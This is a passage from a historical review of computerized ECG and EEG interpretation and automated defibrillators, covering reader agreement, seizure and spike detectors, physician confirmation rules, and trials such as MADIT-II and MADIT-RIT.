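But cardiologists do not agree among themselves. For an enlarged left ventricle alone, Grauer and colleagues counted at least 33 published sets of criteria, none of which detected more than 60% of cases. When the CSE cardiologists read 125 of the ECGs twice, they gave the same diagnosis both times for 76.8% to 90.4% of them. The programs were not necessarily more consistent when the input changed slightly. In the split-recording tests by James Bailey's group in the early 1970s, one program gave similar readings of the two halves for 79.7% of the recordings and another for only 49.8%.

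Despite the CSE results, rule-based programs were still the most common kind in 2002, according to Corabian. Kors writes that his group chose rules for MEANS because a statistical program required a very large collection of patients with independently established diagnoses, which the group had no practical way to obtain. The group also wanted to be able to explain each diagnosis to a cardiologist. This is an advantage when a cardiologist has to sign every report, because the cardiologist can check the program's reasons against the tracing.

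But the cardiologist can also make a correct report wrong. If a statistical program reports the enlarged ventricle in the example above, the tracing looks normal to the cardiologist, who may well delete the statement.

### The computer as a second opinion

Many of the doctors who received the carts' reports were not cardiologists. Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989), in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, tested how such a report influenced their readings. They collected ECGs from 115 consecutive patients admitted to the family practice service of a hospital in Gainesville, Florida. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts first recorded their own readings, knowing only each patient's age and sex. They later received the same tracings with the computer's report and could change their answers.

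The primary care physicians changed 45% of their readings, and the experts changed 39%. Most changes were minor. Only 14 of the 132 changes by the primary care physicians were clinically important, mostly because they concerned a possible heart attack. Half of the 132 changes brought a physician's reading closer to the experts', 17% moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

On balance, the second opinion seems to have helped, but 90% of the changes also brought the reading closer to the computer's. The paper takes this as support for the computer's validity, which goes too far, since physicians who trusted a bad program would also move toward its readings. Agreement with the experts is better evidence, though still a shaky standard, because the two experts agreed completely on only 25 of the 115 tracings.

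The test also showed why the physician's own reading mattered. Eight patients had a probable or definite acute heart attack on the ECG, and the computer gave no strong indication of one in three of them. For one of the three, a 53-year-old woman with raised ST segments in the leads that face the heart's lower wall, the computer reported "nonspecific" changes and suggested causes such as a drug effect or a salt imbalance. The primary care physicians overlooked none of the eight, although they sometimes called the attack only possible or did not say how recent it was.

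These physicians had a particular interest in ECGs, and they had written down their own readings before they saw the computer's. Grauer and colleagues had recommended this habit to less experienced readers in their 1987 guide. They warned that a physician who looks at the printed report first may admit a healthy patient because the report suggests a heart attack, or miss a real heart attack because the report doesn't suggest one.

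The guide set looser rules for experienced readers, who could look at the report first. When the computer reported a normal rhythm and a normal tracing, they had to do little more than add a check mark, and the cart saved time in these cases. An estimate from the 1970s put a cardiologist's average reading time at 97 seconds per ECG, and some authorities thought the computer could cut it by 50% to 75%, to between 24 and 49 seconds. Others found that checking every statement slowed them down.

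*Computer Interpretations of ECGs in Rural Hospitals* (Thompson, 1992) compared the computer's reading alone with that of a physician in rural Canada who used the computer and held a certificate in reading ECGs. Thompson concluded that the computer alone could have led to errors, so its value lay in helping a physician who could already read the tracing.

Doing without the cardiologist seemed more feasible in medical research. In *Diagnostic interpretation of electrocardiograms in population-based research*, de Bruyne, Kors and colleagues (1997) compared the MEANS program and research physicians with cardiologists. They also considered having the program read the ECGs alone or share the work with a cardiologist, and advised that a cardiologist verify findings of a heart attack. In *The coming of age of computerized ECG processing*, Kors and van Herpen (2001) went further and concluded that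 the computer could replace the cardiologist in epidemiological studies and clinical trials. In the studies they reviewed, cardiologists differed from one another at least as much as they differed from the computer.

Their argument is reasonable for research, where consistency matters and an occasional error barely changes an average, but it is weaker on a ward. A simple count of disagreements would give the same weight to two cardiologists differing over the wording of a borderline T wave as to a computer missing a heart attack that both had identified.

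### How confirmation became the rule

The federal agency that reviewed computer services in 1972 concluded that a human had to validate every hospital reading. Over the next decades, professional bodies tried to make the use of ECG programs more rigorous. The 1977 Bethesda Conference on Optimal Electrocardiography, whose reports the *American Journal of Cardiology* published the following year, had several task forces. One tried to standardize the terms that readers use, another set out how to evaluate computer programs, and a third examined costs.

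The work on evaluation led to the CSE collection of patients, but the work on terms had less effect. Grauer and colleagues wrote ten years later that even physicians in the same town still used different words for the same finding. Without common terms or criteria, nobody could certify a program as correct in general, so hospitals had to rely on a physician to judge each report.

The 1987 guide for family physicians told them to check every statement the computer made and then review the whole tracing again for anything it had missed. An editorial comment published with the 1989 Grauer study warned that physicians without ECG training who relied on the computer alone risked legal liability as well as clinical error. Corabian reports that manufacturers also cautioned that their software was meant to assist licensed clinicians and never to replace their decisions. This position also left clinicians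 responsible for the software's mistakes.

The medical case for the rule rested partly on the programs' errors. The 1987 guide called most of them "notoriously inaccurate" for abnormal rhythms. The programs commonly missed pacemaker rhythms and the Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical connection links the atria and the ventricles, and their standard criteria were useless for children. Other errors came from recording faults, such as a patient's muscle tremor or a technician swapping two leads. Smulyan argues that the computer isn't to blame for these, but a physician still has to notice that the report is wrong.

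The programs also had almost no information about the patient, a problem that better rules for reading a single tracing would not have solved. A raised ST segment may be a harmless variant in a healthy young man but a sign of a heart attack in someone with chest pain. Earlier recordings can help a physician tell the two apart, but in 1987 a system that could compare an ECG with previous ones cost $40,000 or more.

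In 2007 joint recommendations from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society, written by Kligfield and colleagues, made explicit the requirement that a qualified reader review computer-read ECGs. This was the first of six statements on the ECG that the societies issued by 2009. The International Society for Computerized Electrocardiology endorsed them, although its meetings drew far more people from industry than from medicine. So there was little open disagreement between the companies that sold the programs and the physicians who checked them. Physicians also had a financial interest in the rule, since they were paid for reading ECGs.

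Whether a physician had to check the ECGs that the computer classified as normal was still unresolved, as it had been in the 1970s. Corabian looked for studies that tested this in healthy adults at routine examinations and found none that could settle the question. The best programs seemed to recognize a normal ECG as accurately as physicians did, but this was not enough to show that a clinic could safely do without expert review.

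The main practical objection to confirmation is that it often comes too late. Heart muscle dies within hours of a blocked artery, so doctors can't wait until morning for a cardiologist to confirm the computer's report. By then, a patient wrongly reported to be having a heart attack may have received a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause serious bleeding, and a patient whose ECG was wrongly reported as normal may have gone home. The cardiologist can then only correct the record and perhaps prompt someone to call the patient back. Later studies measured how often such errors did harm.

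The federal agency had foreseen part of this problem and wanted an experienced reader available around the clock, but the small hospitals that gained most from the cart were the least able to provide one. The doctor at the bedside also looks at the tracing and can catch the computer's mistakes. In Gainesville, the primary care physicians recognized the three heart attacks that the computer had failed to flag clearly. But a tired doctor who has little ECG training and reads the computer's printed interpretation first is much less likely to do the same.

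## Automated EEG analysis as an aid to the reader, 1960s–2017

Most EEG programs measured one property of the recording or picked out short stretches for an expert to examine. They did not produce a draft diagnosis like the one an ECG cart printed.

Researchers started with frequency, because a reader judges the background of an EEG largely by how fast its waves are. Readers sort the waves into four bands: delta (below 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (above 13). A method from 1957 timed the intervals between the points where the signal crosses zero. A regular alpha wave of 10 cycles a second crosses zero every 50 milliseconds, so a program could use these intervals to calculate how much of a recording belonged to each band. Jayakar (1987), in *Rule Based Graded Analysis of Ambulatory Cassette EEGs*, notes that this method is biased toward large waves. Small waves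 riding on a large slow one may never reach zero, in which case the program doesn't count them.

Spectral analysis avoids this bias by calculating how much of the signal's energy lies at each frequency, but it discards the order in which the waves occurred. One spike in a minute of recording barely changes the spectrum, though it may be the only sign of epilepsy.

In theory, such measurements could separate normal EEGs from abnormal ones, as Pipberger had tried to do with the ECG. Yeager, Diamond and colleagues (1975), in San Francisco, explained that progress was slow because the signal was complicated and variable and there were no standard values for the population. They built their own system partly to simplify visual reading and partly to move toward automatic classification.

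Only a few groups tried to have the computer write a report. One program from 1981 turned short segments of background activity into a descriptive summary, but its developers designed it for patients with kidney disease. Jayakar's aim was more typical of the 1980s. He wanted a computer to scan the whole recording and show only the significant parts to a reader, who would make the final decision.

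### Finding a spike

In 1976 Jean Gotman and Pierre Gloor, in Montreal, published a spike detector that later developers often copied. As Stelle (1991) describes it, the program first finds every peak and trough in the signal and treats the line between two neighboring ones as a segment. It then groups segments into longer sequences, so that a large slow wave with small ripples on it is not split into dozens of pieces. Each rising or falling sequence is a half-wave, and a rising half-wave and the falling one next to it form a wave.

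The program then tests each wave for amplitude, sharpness and duration. It compares the amplitude with the background, which, according to Janca, was the average amplitude of the preceding five seconds. If the threshold is three times the background, a wave of 70 microvolts passes when the background averages 20 microvolts but fails when it averages 40. This imitates a human reader, who looks for waves that stand out from their surroundings.

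Sharpness depends on how abruptly the slope reverses at the peak. Many programs of the period measured it with the second derivative, which for a digital signal is roughly

x(n − 1) − 2x(n) + x(n + 1)

where x(n) is the voltage at the peak and the other two are its neighbors. Stelle reports an objection to this measure from the early 1970s. If the same wave is twice as large at one electrode as at another, its second derivative is also twice as large, and a program with a fixed threshold may call it sharp at only one of them. A program can correct for this by comparing the value with a recent average. But then a burst of muscle noise raises the average, and the program may miss a real spike just after it.

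Many harmless waves also pass these tests. A blink produces a large deflection at the front of the head. Healthy people have sharp waves at the crown during sleep, and some people's normal alpha rhythm has pointed peaks. A reader recognizes a blink by its location and a sleep wave by the slow activity around it. Jayakar criticized most programs for judging a wave's shape and ignoring this context.

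Developers added rules to reject the worst interference. Programs commonly classified waves shorter than a cutoff of 18 to 30 milliseconds as muscle activity, and waves that stayed above 500 microvolts for more than 100 milliseconds as movement. But a real spike can last as little as 20 milliseconds, so a strict rule against muscle noise could also remove spikes.

### Finding a seizure

Seizure detectors had a clearer practical purpose, because patients and nurses miss many seizures. Olsen, Lesser and colleagues describe two early tests in *Automatic detection of seizures using electroencephalographic signals*, a patent from Johns Hopkins University. In 1974 a simple electronic circuit made 66 detections in four patients, 20 of them false. Nurses reported 28 seizures in the same period, two of them false, so the circuit found 20 more real seizures. In 1976 a computer recorded 13 seizures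 in two weeks, of which the nursing staff had reported one and the patient had noticed three.

Hospitals monitored some patients' EEGs for days. At the usual paper speed of 30 millimeters a second, one day of EEG filled about 2.6 kilometers of paper. In *Automatic recognition of epileptic seizures in the EEG* (1982), Gotman proposed that hospitals replace the continuous tracing with a selective recording of spikes and seizures.

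His program divides the signal into two-second epochs and breaks each into half-waves. It compares them with a 16-second stretch of background that ended 12 seconds earlier. The gap reduces the risk that a seizure which builds up slowly will count as its own background. As Olsen and colleagues summarize the rules, the program detects a seizure when an epoch meets three conditions:

- The half-waves are on average at least three times as large as those in the background.
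- Their average duration corresponds to a frequency of 3 to 20 cycles a second, or about 25 to 167 thousandths of a second per half-wave.
- Their durations are regular, with a variance below 0.36 times the square of the mean. The standard deviation must therefore be less than 60% of the mean.

According to *Seizure classification with selected frequency bands and EEG montages*, the pattern also had to appear in at least two channels and last four seconds.

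For example, a seizure might reach 70 microvolts at 6 cycles a second against a background of 20 microvolts. Each half-wave lasts about 83 milliseconds, and if the durations typically vary by 20 milliseconds, the measure of irregularity is (20 ÷ 83)², or about 0.06. The program detects this seizure easily, but it misses one that never rises above 50 microvolts or one that mixes fast and slow waves irregularly.

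Toothbrushing can meet the same conditions. The strokes shake the electrodes and produce a large, regular signal of several cycles a second. Chewing produces repeated bursts of muscle activity. Video or the patient's own account would immediately identify either activity, but the program analyzed only the EEG.

Gotman tested the program on 24 scalp recordings and 44 from electrodes inside the brain. False detections were "quite frequent", but he did not consider them a serious problem, because they added little to the tracing and a reader could easily recognize them. According to Jayakar, about 20% of the scalp detections were true seizures.

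Gotman later required the amplitude to stay high for the next eight seconds, which excluded some brief harmless bursts. In *Automatic seizure detection* (1990), he tested the new version on 5,303 hours of recording from 49 patients. The program missed 24% of the 244 seizures. In 41% of the seizures, it made detections when nobody had pressed the patient's alarm button.

The program made about one false detection an hour, or roughly 5,300 in total against 185 detected seizures, so only about one detection in 30 was correct. Gotman nevertheless called the rate low and suggested a more sensitive threshold to catch more seizures. This makes sense when someone will review the detections. If each false detection adds 30 seconds of tracing, the reader has 12 extra minutes to look through for each day of recording, instead of the full 24 hours.

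Missed seizures were a greater danger when a monitoring unit saved only the stretches the program selected, because no reader could recover them later. Gotman therefore concluded that units had to combine the program with an alarm button. Seizures that neither the program nor anyone at the bedside noticed would still be lost.

### Why EEG programs lagged behind ECG programs

An ECG program can average the beats and measure the same waves in every patient, but the EEG has no such repeating unit. Some developers had the computer search for shapes similar to a typical spike followed by a slow wave, but Stelle points out that the slow wave contributes most of the match. The program could therefore report the pattern when there was no spike.

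EEG recordings also contain far more data than ECGs. Olsen writes that the Johns Hopkins monitoring unit collected a megabyte per patient every minute for days or weeks. That is about 1.4 gigabytes per patient per day, a very large amount for a hospital computer at the time.

Developers also had little to test their programs against. The European study of ECG programs could compare readings with diagnoses that doctors had made without the ECG. For an individual EEG spike, the best independent evidence comes from electrodes under the skull. In the 1970s, Lopes da Silva's group compared scalp recordings with recordings made at the same time from such electrodes. Many disturbances that did not match a visible spike on the scalp did match one under the skull, so a program that disagreed with a reader could be right. But surgeons implant these electrodes in very few patients, so most developers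 had to rely on readers.

In a 1974 test of reader agreement that Jayakar reports, five readers marked the spikes in thirty two-minute tracings. Together they marked 948 spikes, but all five agreed on only 104 (11%), and 466 (49%) were marked by only one reader. A detector that found exactly the 104 unanimous spikes would have a sensitivity of 100% if the standard required all five readers to agree, and 11% if one reader was enough. Actual studies used standards as different as agreement by two of five readers and agreement by all three of three, so their results are hard to compare.

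The same five readers agreed on 96% of the recordings when judging each one as a whole. Jayakar attributes the difference to the artificial task of marking every spike, which no reader does in daily practice. A patient with 40 spikes on the left side gets the same diagnosis if the reader counts only 30. But a program that detects spikes one at a time still needs a rule for judging each one.

Readers agree better on seizures. Baumgartner, Koren and Rothmayer (2018), in *Automatic Computer-Based Detection of Epileptic Seizures*, cite a comparison in which one expert marked, on average, 92% of the seizures that another marked, and made 0.117 additional markings an hour. The experts disagreed more about very short seizures and those without a clear end.

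Labeling recordings was also tedious. Jayakar's group collected 100 segments of 30 seconds each from 50 children. Five readers agreed to mark them, but three dropped out because the work took too long.

Jayakar's own program graded each possible spike from 10 to 1, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. The grade depended on the wave's shape and context, including what other channels showed at the same moment. In 60 test segments, waves graded above 7 were significantly more likely to be genuine spikes than those with lower grades, and the program missed less than 4% of the distinct spikes. A reader could start with the highest grades and decide how far down the list to go. However, the test covered only half an hour of EEG, and the program's results were compared with the judgments of only two readers.

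### The 1997 position on quantitative EEG

Measuring frequencies led to a separate dispute about who should interpret the results. In quantitative EEG, a computer calculates values such as the strength of each frequency band at each electrode. It can then compare them with a database of healthy people and display the differences as a colored map of the head. These maps look easier to read than the tracing, and both psychologists and physicians used them.

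In 1997 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society published a joint position that replaced the Academy's *EEG Brain Mapping* (1989). It accepted quantitative EEG for some uses in epilepsy, stroke, dementia and monitoring during surgery, but rejected it for mild head injury, psychiatric and learning disorders, and court cases. The societies wanted it used "only by physicians highly skilled in clinical EEG", and only together with a conventional reading.

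One reason was that the programs ran many statistical tests. If a program compares 100 measurements with those of healthy people and flags any value in the most unusual 5% of the healthy range, it will flag about five in an average healthy person. The societies also warned that mild drowsiness could make a normal EEG look abnormal. A physician who checks the tracing can see that the patient was falling asleep, but the map may show only an excess of slow waves. The societies considered the evidence on head injury conflicting.

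A committee of physicians and psychologists replied in *Limitations of the American Academy of Neurology and American Clinical Neurophysiology Society*. It represented two organizations that promoted biofeedback, in which patients learn to change their own EEG patterns, often guided by quantitative EEG. The committee accused the societies of omitting favorable studies and argued that the two supposedly conflicting studies of head injury had found similar changes. One had examined 608 patients and 108 healthy people, and the committee cited a sensitivity above 95% and a specificity of 89% for the method.

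These figures do not justify using the method on its own. Among 10,000 people of whom 500 have a brain injury, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 1,045, so fewer than a third of the positive results would be right. It might also be harder to distinguish injured people from people with depression or chronic pain than from healthy volunteers. The committee said that examiners could easily prevent or remove the problem of drowsiness, but it cited an unpublished preliminary report by researchers who had developed the head injury test.

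The committee had a better case on who should use the technique. Many of the technique's developers were not physicians, and some of them taught it to physicians. The committee wanted eligibility to depend on training and certification, and saw no benefit in requiring a medical degree. But it agreed that someone had to review the original tracing, so neither side proposed relying on a computer's map alone.

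The restriction also affected payment. The American insurer Aetna's policy *Quantitative EEG (Brain Mapping)* covers the technique only as an addition to traditional EEG, for example to help an expert read a long recording. HCPLive's *Academy Questions Value of QEEG in Attention-Deficit Disorder* reports that the Academy later also found no support for using quantitative EEG to diagnose attention-deficit disorder.

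### Detectors in the monitoring unit

By the 2010s hospitals could buy several seizure detectors. One was Persyst's Reveal. *Seizure detection: evaluation of the Reveal algorithm* tested it in 2004 on 672 seizures from 426 patients. Baumgartner and colleagues list its results with those of other detectors that did not need adjusting for each patient. The false-detection rates ranged from 0.08 to 5.38 an hour. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and is approximate.

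| Test | Hours of EEG | Seizures | Detected | False detections per hour | Share of detections that were seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauri's group | 461 | 253 | 81.4% | 5.38 | 8% |
| Reveal | 1,049 | 672 | 76% | 0.11 | 82% |
| Erlangen group | 25,278 | 794 | 87.3% | 0.22 | 11% |
| Vienna group, three centers | 15,684 | 526 | 81% | 0.29 | 9% |

The choice of recordings contributed much to Reveal's 82%. They averaged two and a half hours per patient and contained a seizure about every 94 minutes, compared with one every 30 hours in the Vienna test. Such short recordings also include less eating and tooth brushing than a week in hospital.

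The Vienna group's test is a better guide to ordinary use. The group's detector found 16 seizures, or 3% of the total, that readers had overlooked in routine review. But it missed about a fifth of all seizures, and more than a third of those that began outside the temporal lobe, whose EEG pattern is often brief or hidden by muscle activity. A reader who reviewed only the marked segments would save hours but miss these seizures too, and would miss fewer by using the marks as a second check on a full review, though this would save little time.

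At 0.29 false detections an hour, a detector produces about seven a day for each patient. A reader can dismiss these in a few minutes the next morning, but as live alarms they would repeatedly call staff to patients who were eating or asleep. According to surveys that Baumgartner and colleagues cite, only 15% to 19% of epilepsy monitoring units used live detection and warning, although many units could not have staff watch patients continuously.

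Spike detectors were less useful in routine work. *Moving the field forward* gives a median of 13 minutes for a specialist to assess and report a 30-minute EEG, so the specialist can review the whole recording. James (1999) tested a detector that found 55.3% of the spikes and made just over seven false detections an hour. Harner (2009), in *Automatic EEG Spike Detection*, concluded that reliable detection without supervision was still not possible after more than three decades of improvements in computers.

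One experiment used computer output that was closer to an ECG machine's draft report. In *Computer-Assisted Interpretation of the EEG Background Pattern*, Lodder, Askamp and van Putten (2014) gave ten experienced readers 45 routine EEGs with computer-generated reports on five features of the background, such as its main frequency and any difference between the two sides. The readers examined each EEG themselves before comparing their findings with the report and correcting its mistakes. This order protected them from automation bias, but it also prevented the computer from shortening the first reading.

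### A shared list of findings

A computer cannot easily learn from thousands of EEG reports if readers describe the same findings in different words. One may write "sharp activity on the left, probably significant" where another writes "left temporal spikes". Beniczky, Aurlien and colleagues (2013) proposed a common vocabulary, SCORE, in *Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG*. *Traduzione e adattamento alla lingua italiana del glossario dei termini*, an Italian edition of the IFCN's EEG glossary, explains that a reader using SCORE selects features from a predefined list. The ILAE and the IFCN sponsored SCORE's development.

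With SCORE, a hospital could produce labels through ordinary reporting, without asking readers to spend extra hours marking tracings as Jayakar had. Developers later used such reports to train SCORE-AI, a neural network for routine EEGs. A reader who mistakes a normal variant for an epileptiform discharge will still select the wrong entry from SCORE's vocabulary. But a report describes the whole recording, and the readers in the 1974 test agreed far better on whole recordings than on single spikes.

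## Devices that read the signal and treat without a clinician, 1980 to the present

A false detection every hour was acceptable in Gotman's seizure detector because a reader would discard it later, but an unnecessary shock from a defibrillator cannot be undone.

The shock usually treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and no longer pump blood. The person collapses within seconds. According to *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, survival falls by 10% to 12% for every minute without a shock, or by 3% to 4% if someone performs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep some blood moving. Without CPR, waiting five minutes for a cardiologist to read the tracing could cut the patient's chance of survival by half or more.

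In February 1980 surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a patient. Automated external defibrillators (AEDs), which bystanders can use, spread over the following decades.

### How an external defibrillator decides

The rescuer sticks two electrode pads to the patient's bare chest. The AED passes a tiny current between them and measures the resistance. If the value is outside the range for a human chest, a pad is probably loose, and the device prompts the rescuer to fix it before analysis begins.

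The AED then tells everyone to stand clear and analyzes the ECG in segments of a few seconds. In a typical design, the program classifies each segment separately and advises a shock only if it finds a shockable rhythm in two of three segments. It first rules out a nearly flat line, because a shock does not help a heart with no electrical activity. It then has to distinguish fibrillation, a continuous irregular wave, from heartbeats with quiet stretches between them.

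A method from 1978 does this by adding the signal to a copy of itself delayed by half a wave:

leakage = Σ|V(t) + V(t − T/2)| ÷ Σ(|V(t)| + |V(t − T/2)|)

Here V is the voltage and T is the average length of one wave. Fibrillation looks roughly like a sine wave, so the voltage half a wave later has about the same size and the opposite sign, the two nearly cancel, and the leakage is close to 0. In a normal ECG, the delayed QRS complex falls on a nearly flat stretch, little cancels, and the leakage is close to 1. The program only has to check whether the leakage is below a threshold between these two values. Developers have proposed many such measures, and *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* compares several on the same recordings, which cardiologists had already labeled.

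A semi-automatic AED reads the heart rhythm autonomously. If its program finds a shockable rhythm, the device charges and the rescuer presses a button to deliver the shock. A fully automatic AED is a closed-loop device that gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself.

A lay rescuer cannot override a "no shock" decision on either type of AED. The shock button on a semi-automatic AED does nothing until the program has advised a shock, and a fully automatic AED has no shock button. This restriction makes sense because a bystander may mistake a faint for a cardiac arrest, and shocking a normally beating heart can cause fibrillation. The rescuer can still prevent a shock by not pressing the button or by disconnecting the pads. If the program wrongly advises no shock, the rescuer continues CPR and the AED analyzes the rhythm again, usually about two minutes later.

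An American Heart Association panel led by Richard Kerber set accuracy goals for these programs in 1997:

| Rhythm | Correct decision | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation with large waves | Shock | Over 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% |
| Flat line | No shock | Over 95% |
| Other rhythms that a shock does not help | No shock | Over 95% |

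Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles and can turn into fibrillation. The panel tolerated more missed shocks than shocks to a normal heart, which is reasonable when the device will soon check again. It set no goal for borderline rhythms, such as fibrillation with very small waves. It also set no separate goals for children, so *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, used the general ones.

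In real cardiac arrests, *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* found a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3%. If an AED with this accuracy analyzes 1,000 rhythms, 300 of them shockable, it correctly advises about 285 shocks and wrongly advises about 5, so 98% of its shock advisories are correct. This positive predictive value is high partly because rescuers attach AEDs only to people who have collapsed.

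Chest compressions make the reading much harder because they shake the electrodes. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* tested a commercial program that detected every segment of ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings, but only 72% when noise from compressions was added. Rescuers therefore have to interrupt CPR for the analysis, and those interruptions reduce survival. The device in the study of real arrests began its analysis during compressions and needed only a five-second pause.

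### The trial in public places

Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004), in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly assigned 993 community units in the United States and Canada, such as shopping malls and apartment complexes, to one of two emergency plans. More than 19,000 people volunteered. Volunteers in both groups learned CPR. Those in one group also learned to use an AED, and their buildings received the devices.

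| | CPR only | CPR and AED |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 107 | 128 |
| Arrests in which the volunteer plan was activated | 53.8% | 69.5% |
| CPR by a bystander | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| Average time from emergency call to first rhythm reading | 8.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Patients shocked with an AED not brought by the emergency services | 2 | 44 |
| Survivors to hospital discharge | 15 | 30 |

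The difference in the number of survivors was statistically significant, and the AEDs gave no inappropriate shocks. The investigators compared numbers of survivors rather than survival rates because they expected volunteers with an AED to report more arrests, which would have distorted the rates.

The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the automated reading. Patients in both groups could get a shock, but those in the CPR-only group usually had to wait for the ambulance, so the trial measured the effect of getting a shock earlier. To isolate the effect of the reading, the investigators would have needed a third group in which someone who could read an ECG arrived just as early with a manual defibrillator.

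The delay alone could plausibly account for much of the difference. For a patient in fibrillation who receives CPR, the chance of survival falls by 3 to 4 percentage points a minute, so saving 2.7 minutes would raise it by 8 to 11 points. Survival differed by about 9 points, 23% against 14%. The comparison is rough because not all patients were in fibrillation or received CPR. The AED group also had about 2,650 more volunteers, who may have contributed to its better result.

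Evidence from Las Vegas casinos also suggests that delay affects survival. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of public defibrillation, reports that 74% of patients survived if they received the first shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, and 49% if it came later. Security officers used AEDs in both groups, so the quality of the reading is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the officers could not have given the shock without an automated reading.

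### How an implanted defibrillator decides

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin near the collarbone, with a wire that runs into the right ventricle. It needs no bystander, but its program has a harder task than an AED's because it monitors a conscious person for years. If it classified the rhythm every ten seconds and wrongly called for a shock in 0.7% of cases, the error rate allowed by the AED study's specificity, the patient would receive about 60 unnecessary shocks a day. Normal beats are easier to classify than the disordered rhythms of a cardiac arrest, but the implanted device still needs far stricter rules than an AED.

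An implantable defibrillator detects fast rhythms mainly by the time between beats, which in milliseconds is 60,000 divided by the rate per minute. A physician divides fast rates into zones. For example, the ventricular tachycardia zone may begin at 170 beats a minute, or 353 milliseconds between beats, and the ventricular fibrillation zone at 200, or 300 milliseconds. The rate must stay in a zone for a set time before the device treats the rhythm.

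In the slower zone, the program also has to decide where the rhythm comes from, since exercise or atrial fibrillation can make the ventricles beat just as fast. Manufacturers use different algorithms, but *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* describes the principles that most of them share:

- **Onset.** Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, whereas the heart speeds up gradually during exercise.
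- **Regularity.** Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between beats irregular.
- **Atria and ventricles.** If the ventricles beat faster than the atria, the rhythm probably starts in the ventricles.
- **Shape.** A beat that starts in the ventricles usually has a different waveform from the patient's normal beat.

The device often treats ventricular tachycardia first with a short burst of rapid pacing, which causes little or no pain, and gives a shock if the pacing fails.

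These checks still fail in some patients. If the atria and ventricles beat equally fast, counting their beats does not show which is driving the rhythm. A 2025 comparison, *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection*, found that this was the most common reason for inappropriate treatment in its patients. The checks also hold back treatment only for a limited time. *Arrhythmia Diagnosis Following an ICD Shock* (John, 2002) explains that the algorithms favor treatment, so a persistently fast heart rate will eventually lead to a shock, whatever its cause.

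Arthur Moss and colleagues published a pivotal trial of implantable defibrillators, MADIT-II, in 2002. They enrolled 1,232 people who had survived a heart attack and whose hearts pumped weakly, and assigned 742 to a defibrillator and 490 to conventional treatment alone. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the defibrillator group died, compared with 19.8% of the other group, a difference of about 56 deaths per thousand patients.

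MADIT-II does not isolate the effect of the automated reading either, because the comparison group had no implanted device. The device's benefit also depends on how likely a patient is to die of a rhythm that a shock can stop. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* notes that a later Danish trial suggested only a limited survival benefit in patients whose heart muscle was weak for reasons other than blocked arteries.

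### Unnecessary shocks and the settings that reduced them

Inappropriate shocks used to be common. *Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* cites older studies in which up to 17% of patients whose defibrillator had a wire in the heart received one, and recent studies with rates as low as 1.9%. Rates still vary by device and patient. They were 13.1% and 11.7% in two studies of defibrillators implanted entirely under the skin, and are 20% to 25% among defibrillator patients born with heart defects.

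*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* uses one patient's recording to illustrate the problem. The patient's earlier ventricular tachycardia had run at about 162 beats a minute, so a physician set the treatment zone to begin at that rate. When atrial fibrillation later drove the ventricles that fast, the device's timing check wrongly indicated that the atria and ventricles were beating independently, and its shape check found less than a 70% match with the normal beat. The device shocked the patient, although the rhythm came from the atria.

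An inappropriate shock causes pain and fear, and it may injure the heart muscle or trigger another abnormal rhythm. In MADIT-II, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. More than 80% of these shocks followed fast rhythms from the atria.

But the shocks may not have caused the deaths, because people with atrial fibrillation tend to have sicker hearts. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a study in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis, but shocks triggered by a faulty wire were not. A wire can fail in any patient, so this suggests the underlying illness explains at least part of the risk.

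The same pattern is stronger for appropriate shocks. In a later trial of detection settings, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* found a sixfold risk of death after an appropriate shock and a 2.6-fold risk after inappropriate treatment. A shock that ends fibrillation has probably saved the patient's life for the moment, so the sixfold risk must largely reflect how ill these patients were.

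A randomized trial avoids this problem. In MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, all 1,500 patients received a defibrillator and the investigators varied only its settings. The table shows how long a rhythm had to last before the device treated it.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 beats a minute | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
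| 250 beats a minute or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths | 34 of 514 (6.6%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

Average follow-up was 1.4 years. The high-rate setting cut the risk of inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. The reduction in deaths with the delayed setting could have been due to chance (P = 0.06). Of the defibrillator trials here, this one comes closest to testing the effect of the device's reading alone, because patients in all three groups could receive the same shock.

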